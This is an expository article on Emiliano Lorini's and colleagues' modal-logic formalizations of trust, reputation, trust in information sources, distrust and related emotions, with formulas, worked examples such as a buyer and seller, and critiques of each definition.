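# Emiliano Lorini's cognitive and logical models of trust in agents

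## What it means to trust someone to act

Emiliano Lorini is an Italian researcher in logic and artificial intelligence at the CNRS, France's national research organization, in Toulouse. With Robert Demolombe, Andreas Herzig and other colleagues, he has built a family of logical models of trust. The models restate a cognitive science theory by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone in modal logic, the branch of logic with symbols for phrases such as "the agent believes that" and "it will always be true that". In this theory, trust is a state of mind with several parts. The truster has a goal and believes that another person, the trustee, is able to do what would achieve it and intends to do so. Defining each part exactly lets researchers work out what follows from trusting someone and what is missing when a person does not.

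Lorini came to the subject from Rome's Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies, where Castelfranchi and Falcone worked. His *Curriculum vitae* (2023) lists a research grant there in 2003, a postdoctoral post there in 2006–2007 and a doctorate in cognitive sciences from Siena in 2007. From 2007 to 2009 he was a postdoc on a project called ForTrust at IRIT, the computer science institute in Toulouse, before the CNRS hired him. Herzig led ForTrust, which ran until 2010 and brought together IRIT, the Rome institute and the École des Mines in Saint-Étienne. According to Institut Henri Fayol's *Social trust analysis and formalization (ForTrust)*, the partners planned to test Castelfranchi's theory against the needs of computer security, add what it lacked, express the result in logic and program it into software agents.

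### Why a probability is not enough

Many economists and game theorists treat trust as an estimate of probability. The sociologist Diego Gambetta held that we trust someone when we think he is likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, that we would consider cooperating with him. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that if trust is only a probability, the word adds nothing to the calculation of risk, and social scientists should drop it.

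Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, accept Williamson's inference but reject its premise. They imagine an anxious father, Mr. Brown, whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. Mr. Brown will ask his son about the boy's character and upbringing rather than for the probability that the boy will assault her, and he will not care about the color of the boy's car. A theory that takes the probability as given cannot explain why the boy's character and upbringing are relevant to it and the color of his car is not.

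Castelfranchi and Falcone also argue that a single probability of success does not show whether the risk lies in a person's willingness or ability. Suppose, for illustration, that one courier is 95% likely to try to make a delivery and, if he tries, 60% likely to succeed, while another is 60% likely to try and, if he tries, 95% likely to succeed. Each has a 57% chance of delivering. A map or some training would help the first courier but would do little for the second, who needs a better reason to try. They add that people may decide differently in the two cases even though the overall risk is the same. They support this psychological claim with examples, not experiments, but the two couriers would need different help whether or not it is true.

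Decision theory allows separate probabilities for a trustee's skill and will, as an economist could point out. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves compute a degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of the truster's beliefs about the trustee's opportunity, ability and actual performance. They object to a single opaque figure, so an economist who splits that figure into skill and will has adopted the part of their theory that matters here. The preference for reasons over a bare score persists in Costantini and Pitoni's *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making*, which builds trust into the reasoning of artificial agents as a condition on what they may intend, choose and delegate.

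### From four conditions to a formula

The version of the theory that Lorini and his colleagues adopted has four conditions. Agent i trusts agent j with an action α, as a means to φ, exactly when all four hold:

1. φ is one of i's goals;
2. i believes that j is capable of doing α;
3. i believes that j has the power to bring φ about through α;
4. i believes that j intends to do α.

In Castelfranchi and Falcone's longer list from 2000, the truster also believes, among other things, that the trustee will not waver and is self-confident.

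Herzig, Lorini and colleagues expressed the four conditions in modal logic in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation* (2008). They called the result occurrent trust, which is trust that someone will do a particular thing here and now, rather than a standing trust in what someone would do if the occasion arose. Their language needs operators for four things.

Bel_i φ means that i believes φ. In the usual semantics, this holds when φ is true in every situation compatible with i's beliefs. The operator obeys the standard KD45 laws, so an agent's beliefs do not contradict one another and the agent is aware of what it does and does not believe. Pref_i φ means that i prefers φ to be true. Henceforth φ means that φ holds from now on, and Eventually φ means that φ holds sooner or later.

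The logic uses two operators for action, because what someone could do differs from what she is about to do. After_{j:α} φ means that φ holds after every possible performance of α by j, whether or not j ever performs it. Does_{j:α} φ means that j is about to do α and that φ will hold afterwards. The two operators are linked by a law that if Does_{j:α} φ is true, then φ holds after at least one possible performance of α by j. The remaining symbols are ⊤, which stands for something trivially true, and ⊥, which stands for a contradiction.

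The goal is written **Pref_i Eventually φ**, which means that i prefers the futures in which φ comes true at some point. Since ⊤ is true in every future, this definition gives every agent some trivial goals. Herzig and colleagues pointed to the standard fix, which is to add that i does not yet believe φ, but left it out to keep the formula short.

Agent i's belief that j is capable of doing α is written **Bel_i ¬After_{j:α}⊥**. After_{j:α}⊥ means that a contradiction holds after every possible performance of α by j. Contradictions never hold, so this is true only if there are no possible performances, that is, if j cannot do α. Its negation therefore means that j can do α, and the full formula means that i believes this.

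Belief in power is written **Bel_i After_{j:α} φ**, which means that i believes φ will result however j does α. This is demanding, and Herzig and colleagues remark that a more elaborate version could require only that α make φ more likely. They also concede that having power usually involves knowing that one has it. A thief who does not know the combination has no power to open the safe, even though some sequence of turns would open it.

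Belief in intention is **Bel_i Pref_j Does_{j:α}⊤**. Here j prefers to be doing α now, and ⊤ fills the place of the result because the intention concerns the act, whatever comes of it. The idea that an intention is a kind of preference about one's own action comes from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Putting the four together gives

```
OccTrust(i, j, α, φ)  =  Pref_i Eventually φ
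                         ∧ Bel_i ¬After_{j:α}⊥
                         ∧ Bel_i After_{j:α} φ
                         ∧ Bel_i Pref_j Does_{j:α}⊤
```

where ∧ means "and". Everything about the trustee stands inside the scope of Bel_i, so the formula can be true of someone who is wrong about j on every point. It defines trusting, and leaves open whether the trustee deserves it.

Castelfranchi and Falcone counted ability, together with willingness, as part of trust *in* the person, and kept it apart from trust in the circumstances. The formula still separates skill from willingness, but it doesn't separate skill from opportunity, because "j can do α" covers both. After_{j:α}⊥ is true both for a seller who has never learned to use the shipping software and for one whose computer is broken. A later paper, *A simple logic of trust based on propositional assignments*, names ability and opportunity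 as separate ingredients, in a logic whose only actions are making a given statement true or making it false.

*A logic of trust and reputation* (Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, 2010), the journal version of the 2008 paper, is longer but changes relatively little. It refers to an agent's choices instead of preferences. *Trust in complex actions* (Bourdon, Feuillade and colleagues, 2010), which Herzig and Lorini co-wrote, restates the journal definition, which has the same four parts. The goal is now that i chooses futures where φ holds, and the intention is that j chooses that α is about to happen. Capability becomes Feasible_{j:α}⊤, "some performance of α is possible", which is ¬After_{j:α}⊥ in different notation.

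Bourdon and colleagues then relaxed the power condition. The original requires φ to hold immediately after the action, although the truster's goal is only that φ hold eventually. This is too strict for trust in a chain of actions by several agents, because the first action rarely produces the final result. They therefore require only that φ hold at some point after the action.

### A buyer, a seller and a parcel

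The recurring example in these papers is a buyer who wants to own a product and trusts a seller to send it. The buyer believes that the seller can send the product, that sending it will get it to the buyer, and that the seller intends to send it. Taken literally, the example requires the relaxed power condition, because a parcel arrives some time after it is posted. Alternatively, "send" can be defined to cover the whole journey.

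If the buyer loses interest in the product but still believes all three things about the seller, the buyer merely predicts a delivery. Castelfranchi and Falcone require the truster to have a goal in order to separate trust from prediction. Demolombe, in a paper on graded trust (*Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies*, AAMAS 2009), reports that the logician Andrew Jones treats this goal as common but optional. It sounds natural to say of a shop one has no present use for, "I'd trust them to deliver." Herzig and colleagues account for that remark with standing trust, for which it is enough that the buyer might one day want the product. This seems adequate for shops, but it is less clear that it covers a person who trusts a stranger's doctor to keep the stranger's secrets.

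Suppose instead that the belief in capability is missing. The seller means well, but the buyer has heard that she is ill and that nobody else can ship the goods. The buyer is left with confidence in the seller's good will. If the buyer is convinced that the seller *cannot* send the product, the belief in power follows automatically, because when an action cannot be performed, any claim about all its possible performances is true, including the claim that they all end with the buyer receiving the product. Belief in power is therefore informative only when the buyer also believes that the seller is capable of acting.

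Without the belief in power, the buyer thinks that the seller can and will post the parcel, but that it won't arrive. Herzig and colleagues distinguish the capability to send the parcel from the power to make it arrive. To send it, the seller needs some address for the buyer, even a wrong one. For it to arrive, the address must be right and the postal service must not be on strike.

Finally, the buyer may doubt the seller's intention. The seller has the goods and the correct address, but the buyer suspects that she will keep the money. Her willingness to send the goods may depend on her believing that the buyer has ordered and paid, that the buyer can prove it, and that somebody might punish her for failing to deliver. A receipt or a complaints procedure can therefore restore the buyer's belief in her intention, though neither would help during a postal strike. As with the two couriers, different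 reasons for distrust call for different remedies, and here each reason corresponds to a separate conjunct.

In all these cases the buyer lacks a belief, which is weaker than believing the opposite. A buyer with no opinion about the seller's intentions neither trusts nor distrusts her, so distrust needs its own definition.

### Why the truster expects success

Someone who trusts a seller to send a product expects to get it. None of the four conditions includes this expectation, and it does not follow from them by the laws introduced so far. The conditions require the buyer to believe that the seller can send the product, wants to send it and would succeed by sending it, but not that the seller will send it.

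Jomi Hübner, Lorini, Laurent Vercouter and Herzig supply the missing step in another paper for the AAMAS workshop. They adopt as an axiom that an agent who can do an action and prefers to be doing it now is about to do it:

```
(¬After_{j:α}⊥ ∧ Pref_j Does_{j:α}⊤)  →  Does_{j:α}⊤
```

The buyer believes both halves of the left-hand side. Agents in this logic believe its laws and what follows from their beliefs, so the buyer believes Does_{j:α}⊤, that the seller is about to send the product. The buyer also believes After_{j:α} φ, that every possible sending ends with the buyer owning it. What is true after every possible sending is true after the actual one, so the buyer believes Does_{j:α} φ, that the seller is about to send the product and the buyer will own it afterwards. With the relaxed power condition, "will own it afterwards" becomes "will own it at some point afterwards".

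Hübner and colleagues add the converse axiom, that an agent does only what it prefers to do. Capability plus intention is then equivalent to action, so the definition of trust needs only three clauses: the goal, the belief that j is about to do α, and the belief in power. This is convenient for programming, but when a truster doubts that the seller will act, the shorter definition has no clause to show whether the doubt concerns capability or intention. The four-part version keeps that distinction, which is what set trust apart from a probability, so it better explains why somebody withholds trust.

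The axiom does not allow for someone who is able and resolved to get out of bed this minute but stays there. Herzig and colleagues were more cautious in 2008, saying that capability and intention entail the action, or at least an attempt at it. The axiom is tolerable because occurrent trust concerns an action here and now, and an intention to post a parcel now leaves little time for second thoughts. An intention to post it next month can fade, and Castelfranchi and Falcone's longer list includes a belief in the trustee's persistence to cover that risk. The converse axiom is harder to accept as a general truth, since people do things by accident, but this matters less for trust because few people trust anyone to do something by accident.

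### The robber and the nurse

Bonnefon, Longin and Nguyen (2009), in *A Logical Framework for Trust-Related Emotions*, think the four conditions are necessary for trust but not sufficient. In their example, a robber wants to steal something from the second floor of a mansion while a nurse is on the first floor. He wants her to stay there, and believes that she can, that her staying makes the theft possible, and that she intends to stay. By the definition, he trusts her to stay downstairs so that he can rob the house. Bonnefon and colleagues are reluctant to call this trust because the robber and the nurse have no agreement. They therefore add a fifth condition, that it is publicly established between truster and trustee that the trustee will do the action. A boss who trusts a secretary to prepare a report for a meeting meets all five.

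Part of the discomfort probably comes from what happens when things go wrong. If the nurse walks upstairs, the robber has miscalculated, but he cannot complain that she let him down, whereas the boss can complain of being let down if the report is not ready.

The fifth condition does not quite capture this. Bonnefon and colleagues represent "publicly established" with what they say is the standard operator for common belief, meaning that both parties believe something, believe that the other believes it, and so on. If the robber comes in disguised as a plumber and the nurse tells him that she'll be downstairs all evening, it becomes common belief between them that she will stay there. All five conditions then hold, even though she has not agreed to do anything for him.

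Their logic also differs from Lorini's in that After_{j:α} φ means only "if j is about to do α, then φ holds next". Capability is still ¬After_{j:α}⊥, so j can do α exactly when j is about to do α. A truster who believes that the nurse *can* stay downstairs therefore already believes that she *will*, and the separate belief about her intention adds nothing to the prediction.

Much ordinary trust involves no agreement, which counts against requiring one. Mr. Brown may trust the boy who is out with his daughter, though he and the boy have never spoken. A pedestrian trusts an approaching driver to stop at the red light. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe trust as the mental side of relying on someone, and on their account a person relies on another whenever his own plan includes the other's action, as the robber's does. They also allow trustees that have no minds and so cannot make agreements.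 Herzig and colleagues state that the trustee need not be aware of the truster's goal. They caution, however, that if i knows that j believes i wants the opposite of φ, then i should not trust j, because a helpful trustee would act on the mistaken belief.

Another way to exclude the robber doesn't require an agreement. In *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, Leturc and Bonnet (2018) compare Lorini's definition, in which the trustee need only intend the action, with one by Smith and colleagues, in which the truster must believe that the trustee intends the *result*. The second definition excludes the robber because he knows that the nurse intends to stay downstairs but doesn't intend the burglary to go undisturbed. It still covers ordinary sales, since a seller normally does intend the buyer to get the goods. But this test is also too strict in some cases. The pedestrian trusts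 the driver to stop at the red light, even though the driver may be thinking only of the fine.

On balance, the evidence favors leaving the agreement out of the general definition of trust. The robber's attitude seems an odd example of trust mainly because trust so often comes with promises, and a separate notion of trust in a promise can account for that without denying that Mr. Brown trusts the boy. The drawback is that "trust", as Lorini and his colleagues use the word, includes detached reliance on people who would be appalled to learn of it.

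### Does the truster have to feel sure?

Another objection is that belief is too weak an attitude. Someone who fully trusts a friend to keep an appointment feels certain that the friend will come. Modal logic can express this certainty as a belief that one *knows*, which is stronger than belief alone for most notions of knowledge.

The complaint is only partly right about the 2008 formula, because the formula's belief operator is stronger than the English word "believe". Bel_i φ means that φ is true in every situation agent i considers possible, and by the KD45 laws an agent also believes that whatever it believes is true. A buyer who trusts a seller in this sense sees no possibility that the product will fail to arrive, yet people insure parcels from sellers they trust. The operator is also hard to reconcile with Castelfranchi and Falcone's own view that trust is never certainty and that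 the truster always accepts some risk.

The yes-or-no operator is therefore too strong for ordinary trust, while the objector wants an attitude at least as strong for complete trust. Expressing both kinds of trust requires a language with more than one strength of belief. *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust* (Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, 2009) distinguishes plausible from certain belief and then introduces comparative trust. Hübner and colleagues instead give each belief a number between 0 and 1, and the 2008 operator is the limiting case at 1. The buyer can then be nearly sure that the seller will post the parcel and rather less sure that it will arrive.

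## Standing trust, reputation and trust in what others say

The four conditions define trust in an action about to happen. But people also trust a shop when they don't need anything from it today, or a dealer they know only by reputation. Herzig and colleagues define both attitudes with the same parts: a goal, capability, power and intention.

### Trust that waits for an occasion

Dispositional trust weakens each part to fit an occasion that may not have arrived. The truster needs only a potential goal, meaning that i has not ruled out wanting φ one day. And i need not believe that j is capable and willing right now. It is enough to believe that, from now on, j will be so whenever certain conditions hold. The letter κ stands for these conditions:

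```
DispTrust(i, j, α, φ)  =  ¬Bel_i Henceforth ¬Pref_i Eventually φ
                          ∧ Bel_i Henceforth (κ_cap → ¬After_{j:α}⊥)
                          ∧ Bel_i Henceforth (κ_pow → After_{j:α} φ)
                          ∧ Bel_i Henceforth (κ_int → Pref_j Does_{j:α}⊤)
```

In the parcel example, κ_cap rules out illness and κ_pow rules out a postal strike. These conditions depend on the action, so a logical analysis adds little. The condition for willingness, κ_int, is more interesting, and Demolombe and Lorini formalized two versions of it.

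The first is goal adoption, where κ_int is **Bel_j Pref_i Does_{j:α}⊤**. The trustee will intend the action whenever she believes that the truster wants her to do it. A neighbor who would water your plants if she thought you wanted her to is willing in this sense. The second is obedience, where κ_int is **Bel_j Oblig Does_{j:α}⊤** and Oblig means "it is obligatory that". A pharmacist who fills every prescription she believes she is bound to fill is obedient, whether or not she cares what the customer wants. Both versions depend on what the trustee believes, so if your message never reaches the neighbor, her good will gives her no reason to come. Herzig and colleagues add that a trustee may act for a reward or from altruism, so neither version is necessary for willingness.

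Under this definition, someone can count as trusting a trustee they expect never to be able to rely on. Suppose a buyer thinks that a seller ships only when paid in gold, and that nobody will ever pay her in gold. For the buyer, "whenever she is paid in gold, she intends to ship" is then true simply because she is never paid in gold, and it would be just as true of a swindler. Herzig and colleagues mention a repair but leave it out for simplicity. It replaces the potential goal with the stronger requirement that i must not rule out a moment at which i wants φ and all three conditions hold together.

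Dispositional trust turns into occurrent trust when the occasion arrives. Suppose that i has dispositional trust in j, now has the goal φ, and believes that κ_cap, κ_pow and κ_int all hold. The proof takes four steps:

1. By the definition, i believes Henceforth (κ_int → Pref_j Does_{j:α}⊤). Whatever holds from now on holds now, so i believes κ_int → Pref_j Does_{j:α}⊤.
2. Since i also believes κ_int, and believes what follows from i's beliefs, i believes Pref_j Does_{j:α}⊤. This is the belief in j's intention.
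3. The same reasoning with κ_cap and κ_pow gives the beliefs in capability and power.
4. Together with the goal, these are the four conditions of occurrent trust.

The converse fails, since someone can trust a stranger to hold a door this once without expecting anything of him later.

The theorem also shows that, under goal adoption, a buyer must believe that the seller *believes* he wants the parcel in order to trust her to be sending it. An order confirmation gives him that belief. A buyer who has heard nothing since ordering may still have dispositional trust in the seller without trusting her to be sending this parcel.

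### What a group accepts and what its members think

Reputation is defined like dispositional trust, but with a group in place of the truster. Agent j has a reputation in group I for doing α to achieve φ if φ is a potential goal of the group, and the group believes that j will have the capability, power and intention whenever the relevant conditions hold. Herzig and colleagues count whatever ought to be the case according to the group as a group goal. They require a goal because it sounds odd to say that someone has a reputation for drinking coffee after lunch when nobody has a stake in it.

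Group belief here means public acceptance, an idea from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela. It differs from common belief, which requires every member to hold the belief personally. For example, a club of twelve stamp collectors might agree to put Nora on its list of approved dealers, and at meetings all the members treat her as honest. One member, Paul, noticed odd perforations on the last stamp she sold him and suspects a forgery, but he has told no one. The club still believes, in Tuomela's sense, that Nora sells genuine stamps. Paul believes that the club believes this, because members know what their group accepts, but he doesn't believe it himself. These beliefs don't contradict each other. Nora could keep her reputation even if all twelve members privately doubted her, but if reputation required common belief, Paul's doubt alone would be enough to end it.

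Herzig and colleagues compared this definition with several working systems. An eBay-style score pools the experience of many people, but it does not separate a seller's capability from her intentions or relate either to a particular group or goal. In FIRE, a model for software agents, trust is one agent's estimate of the probability that another will perform an action, and reputation is the same kind of estimate computed from other agents' experiences. FIRE has no evaluation that a group shares, so it cannot represent the difference between Paul's opinion of Nora and the club's. Herzig and colleagues used the features of their own definition as the criteria for comparison, so their model was bound to come out best. Unlike their definition, eBay and FIRE compute an evaluation from reports. The 2008 paper leaves open how a group comes to accept that a dealer is honest, and how an individual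 should use her reputation when deciding whether to trust her.

### Six ways to trust a source

A newcomer to the club learns about Nora from its members, so he has to decide whether to believe them. Leturc and Bonnet object to treating telling as an action and applying the four conditions to it. They argue that the result of telling i that ψ is that i believes ψ, so i would need to have the goal of believing ψ in order to trust the speaker. A patient awaiting test results, for example, does not have the goal of believing that she has cancer.

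The 2008 language has a partial answer, because it can express the goal of finding out *whether* ψ, as Pref_i Eventually (Bel_i ψ ∨ Bel_i ¬ψ). But the patient would achieve this goal by accepting any answer, even a false one. If she is gullible, every doctor has the power to settle the question for her. Trust in a source therefore also needs a link between what the source says and what is true.

Demolombe had identified six such links, and Lorini and Demolombe took them up in 2008. In *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, Amgoud and Demolombe (2014) write Inf_{j,i} φ for "j has informed i that φ". Trusting j in one of the six properties means believing the matching conditional.

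| Property of j | Conditional | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Inf_{j,i} φ → Bel_j φ | If j tells i that φ, j believes it |
| Competence | Bel_j φ → φ | If j believes φ, it is true |
| Validity | Inf_{j,i} φ → φ | If j tells i that φ, it is true |
| Cooperativity | Bel_j φ → Inf_{j,i} φ | If j believes φ, j tells i |
| Vigilance | φ → Bel_j φ | If φ is true, j believes it |
| Completeness | φ → Inf_{j,i} φ | If φ is true, j tells i |

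Two of the properties, validity and completeness, follow from the others. If i trusts j's sincerity and competence, i believes that if j says φ, j believes it, and that if j believes φ, it is true, so i trusts j's validity. If i trusts j's vigilance and cooperativity, i believes that if φ is true, j believes it, and that if j believes φ, j says so, so i trusts j's completeness.

Neither derivation works in reverse. If a doctor passes on a diagnosis from an assistant whom the patient considers sincere and competent, the patient can trust the validity of what the doctor says without trusting the doctor's own sincerity or competence. Conversely, a patient may be sure that her doctor can recognize cancer but not believe him when he tells her she is healthy, because she suspects that he hides bad news.

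People who trust a source's completeness can learn from its silence. Amgoud and Demolombe describe a guard whose job is to warn the people in a building when the elevator fails. If they trust his completeness and hear nothing, they conclude that the elevator is working. If they trust only his cooperativity, they can conclude only that he does not *believe* it has failed, since he may be asleep. Drawing either conclusion also requires that messages always arrive and that people notice when none has.

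Each of these conditionals is true whenever its second half is true, so someone who already believes φ automatically trusts everyone's validity about φ, even that of known liars. Amgoud and Demolombe also have a graded version in which a conditional at the highest grade must hold in all situations, which removes this problem. Someone can then believe φ and still think that a liar would have said φ even if it were false.

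### Degrees of trust

In 2008 Lorini and Demolombe made trust a matter of degree by grading the beliefs it involves. Demolombe's AAMAS paper describes their construction, in which each agent has a series of nested sets of possible situations. Agent i believes φ with strength at least x if φ is true throughout set x, and with strength exactly x if φ is also false somewhere in the next larger set. A stronger belief therefore holds across a wider range of possibilities.

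The derivation of validity also works when trust comes in degrees. Suppose that i trusts j's sincerity with strength 4 and competence with strength 2. Set 2 lies inside set 4, so both conditionals hold throughout set 2, and i trusts j's validity with at least the lower strength, 2. Castelfranchi and Falcone multiply instead, which gives a different result for long chains. If a rumor depends on ten independent links, each with a probability of 0.9, multiplying gives about 0.35, while taking the weakest link gives 0.9. Strengths that only rank beliefs cannot be multiplied, but taking the minimum makes hearsay look safer than it is.

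Demolombe argues that a single grade of trust fails to distinguish the strength of the truster's belief from the regularity of the trustee's behavior, and therefore gives each its own independent grade. Suppose i has checked five of j's opinions and found four correct. The evidence suggests that j is very competent, but i believes this only weakly because five cases are few. If four of the next five are also correct, i's estimate of j's competence stays the same and i's confidence in it grows. If three of the next five are wrong, the estimate falls to six out of ten. The separate grades are useful because a truster who is unsure about j should gather more evidence, whereas one who is sure that j is mediocre should look for someone else.

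### When trusted sources disagree

Degrees of trust matter most when two sources contradict each other. Lorini, Jiang and Perrussel (2014), in *Trust-based belief change*, model how an announcement changes a listener's beliefs, depending on how much the listener trusts the speaker. In their example, Bill asks two brokers, Mary and Jack, whether a stock will rise.

Bill gives each possible situation a number from 0 to 5 for how exceptional he finds it. The strength of his belief in a statement is the number of the least exceptional situation in which it is false. If that number is 0, he does not believe the statement. He also has a degree of trust in each broker's judgment on each statement. If he does not trust a broker on a statement, the announcement leaves his beliefs as they were. If he does trust the broker, he can follow one of two policies:

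- **Additive policy.** Bill lowers the numbers of all situations in which the statement is true by the same amount, so that the least exceptional of them reaches 0. He raises the numbers of the situations in which it is false by his degree of trust, up to the maximum of 5.
- **Compensatory policy.** Bill lowers the numbers of situations in which the statement is true by his degree of trust, stopping at 0. He raises the numbers of the others by the same degree, but only if he did not already believe the statement false.

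Suppose Bill starts with no opinion and trusts Mary to degree 3 and Jack to degree 1. If both predict a rise, his belief in it has strength 3 + 1 = 4 under either policy. If Mary predicts a rise and Jack then contradicts her, the policies give different results.

| Stage | Number for "rises" | Number for "does not rise" | Bill's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | None |
| After Mary, either policy | 0 | 3 | Rises, strength 3 |
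| After Jack, additive | 1 | 0 | Does not rise, strength 1 |
| After Jack, compensatory | 0 | 2 | Rises, strength 2 |

Under the additive policy, Bill believes whichever trusted speaker he hears last, however little he trusts that speaker. The compensatory result, 3 − 1 = 2, is more sensible, but it also depends on the order of the forecasts. If Bill hears the same two forecasts with Jack's first, "rises" goes up to 1. Mary's forecast then brings it back to 0, but because Bill already disbelieved her, he leaves "does not rise" at 0 and ends with no opinion.

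Repetition also causes trouble. If Mary makes her forecast twice, Bill adds her 3 twice and reaches the maximum, though he has learned nothing new. The numbers record how exceptional each situation is but not who said what. In an earlier framework, Perrussel, Lorini and Thévenin's *From Signed Information to Belief*, agents remember the source of each piece of information and give priority to the most reliable sources. Bill would side with Mary whichever forecast he heard first, and could give her reliability as the reason.

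In the work of Lorini and colleagues, a listener accepts information based on trust in the speaker, whereas in some other theories the listener accepts a claim only if it fits what they already believe. Intelligence officers seem to attend mainly to how credible a message is and use the reliability of its source to adjust that judgment, according to *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024). The compensatory policy is partly similar, since a strong prior belief survives contradiction by a weakly trusted source. *A Belief-Based Approach to Measuring Message Acceptability*, by Da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata, also takes into account what the listener believes about the source's goals, so in Bill's case it would matter whether Jack earns a commission on the sale.

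### Trust without a theory of the trustee's mind

Lorini and colleagues take Bill's degrees of trust as given rather than deriving them from beliefs about Mary's sincerity or competence. This follows the computer scientist Churn-Jung Liau, whose 2003 logic has a separate operator for trust in someone's judgment. Its main law is that if i believes that j has told i that φ, and trusts j's judgment on φ, then i believes φ. The law is simple and needs no psychology, but Dastani et al. (2005) point out that it does not explain where trust comes from. They add topics, so that trust in one statement can support trust in another on the same topic. They also add questions, so that a source can earn trust with an answer that agrees with what the listener already believes. This check is practical, but it favors sources who share the listener's mistakes.

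Leturc and Bonnet also use a separate operator, but for trust in sincerity, and they still connect it to the trustee's beliefs. If i trusts j's sincerity about φ, then i believes that j believes φ. An agent can trust two witnesses who contradict each other, since both may be sincere, but cannot trust one witness's sincerity about both a statement and its negation. Liau's logic allows an agent to trust one witness about both, which suits a listener who asks an expert a yes-or-no question and is ready to accept either answer.

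Some recent logics don't model the trustee's mind. Jiang, Naumov and Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs*, start from an incident in April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. Within two minutes the S&P 500 had fallen by 0.95%. A former trader blamed algorithms that trade on the news. In the model, the tweet is a piece of data that is trustworthy in some possible situations and not in others. Someone who trusts it believes whatever is true in every situation that fits the published data and in which the tweet is trustworthy. Both a real attack and a false report fit the published tweet, but the tweet is trustworthy only in the first situation, so a trading program that trusts it acts as if there had been an attack.

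This suits data feeds and sensors, which have no intentions. It also avoids the question of whose sincerity failed, which is awkward to answer with the six properties. The agency's reporters had not lied, because they had not written the tweet. But the logic has no degrees of trust, and it does not represent why the data were wrong, which one would need to know to prevent the same error from happening again. Jiang and colleagues also do not address how to revise what one trusts. If no situation that fits the data makes the trusted sources trustworthy, the truster believes everything, including contradictions.

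In *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge*, Pezlar (2026) bases trust in programs on verification. If someone has verified φ, φ can be trusted, and trust extends to what one builds on φ. Verification can't be inferred from trust, so a program that people trust on good grounds can still fail. The theory needs one operator and two rules, whereas a logic of the trustee's mind needs separate operators for belief, preference, action and time. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2012) remark that formalizing even part of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory has proved complex.

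Pezlar's operator does not specify who trusts whom, so it cannot express one person trusting a program that another distrusts. Verification is also a poor starting point for the trust that people place in someone untested. Adding the natural-looking axiom that nobody trusts a contradiction implies that nothing trusted is false, which is hard to reconcile with programs that fail. Pezlar keeps this axiom optional. Doneda et al. (2025) also work with rules of proof, but allow for graded claims, uncertain information and attitudes of non-trust.

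As with the two couriers, knowing the reason for doubting a human source helps the truster choose a remedy. A thermometer or a news feed has no beliefs, so sincerity and competence do not apply to it, but validity and completeness do, because neither is defined in terms of the source's beliefs. A truster can derive validity and completeness from sincerity, competence, vigilance and cooperativity when the source is a person, and from testing when it is a machine.

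## Distrust and the emotions that go with trust

Castelfranchi and colleagues distinguish distrust and mistrust from a lack of trust. A person lacks trust when any of the four conditions fails, as when a collector meets an unknown dealer at a fair and does not know whether she sends what she sells. Distrust requires a negative belief. The collector distrusts the dealer if he wants a stamp and believes that she does not intend to send it. For Castelfranchi and Falcone, mistrust is a negative evaluation of someone, so a collector who regards a dealer as a forger can mistrust her even when he wants no stamps.

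Other researchers use the words differently. Marsh and Dibben use "mistrust" for a change in a relationship, such as the one that follows a betrayal, and *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics* (2026) adopts their scheme.

The main papers on trust and emotion are by Lorini's Toulouse colleagues Bonnefon, Longin and Nguyen, who use the definition of distrust that he helped write. Bonnefon and colleagues formalize it as

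```
Distrust(i, j, α, φ)  =  Goal_i φ
                         ∧ ( Bel_i ¬After_{j:α} φ
                             ∨ (Poss_i After_{j:α} φ ∧ Bel_i ¬Intend_j α) )
```

Here ∨ means "or". Goal_i φ means that i prefers futures in which i comes to believe φ, and Intend_j α means that j prefers futures in which she does α. Poss_i φ means that i does not rule φ out, and is short for ¬Bel_i ¬φ. So agent i distrusts j when i wants φ and either believes that α could fail to produce φ, or thinks that α might work but believes that j does not intend to do α.

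Trust requires believing both After_{j:α} φ and Intend_j α, while distrust requires believing that one of them is false. Someone with consistent beliefs therefore cannot both trust and distrust the same person over the same action and result. A patient can, however, trust a surgeon to operate well and distrust her when it comes to returning his calls. The 2026 model instead gives each relationship one number for trust and another for distrust, and both can be high at once.

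The formula also misses the case where i believes that j cannot do α at all. Bonnefon and colleagues read Bel_i ¬After_{j:α} φ as a belief that j is unable to do α, and give the example of a boss who thinks that a new employee cannot prepare a report. But After_{j:α} φ is automatically true when j cannot do α, so a boss who is convinced that an eager employee cannot prepare the report doesn't distrust him under either alternative. Adding Bel_i After_{j:α}⊥, the belief that j cannot do α, as a third alternative would cover this case.

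### Emotions as beliefs and goals

These logics follow psychologists such as Andrew Ortony and Richard Lazarus, who explain emotions by how people judge events in relation to what they want. Each emotion has a cognitive structure, the combination of beliefs and goals a person has when feeling it. Lorini's contributions include a survey with Jonathan Ben-Naim and Longin, *Formalisation de systèmes d'agent cognitif, de la confiance, et des émotions*, and several separate logics of emotion. In the survey's example, Tom feels joy about passing an exam because he wanted to pass and believes he did. Ben-Naim and colleagues stress that this structure is only part of the emotion. The definition omits how joy feels and how strong it is.

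Lorini had worked on such emotions since his Master's project, which Castelfranchi supervised. In *The Cognitive Anatomy and Functions of Expectations Revisited*, he recalls that their first joint paper, in 2003, dealt with hope, fear, disappointment and relief. Bonnefon and colleagues define the same four emotions as follows.

| Emotion | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hope that φ | Goal_i φ ∧ Poss_i Eventually φ | A debutante wants someone to ask her to dance and thinks that someone may |
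| Fear that φ | Goal_i ¬φ ∧ Poss_i Eventually φ | An employee wants to keep his job and thinks that he may lose it |
| Disappointment that φ | i remembers hoping a moment ago that ¬φ, and has just learned φ | The debutante learns that nobody will ask her |
| Relief that φ | i remembers fearing a moment ago that ¬φ, and has just learned φ | The employee learns that he will keep his job |

Someone unsure about φ can hope for φ and fear its opposite at the same time. This fits the article *Hope*, which describes anxiety as involving both hope and fear.

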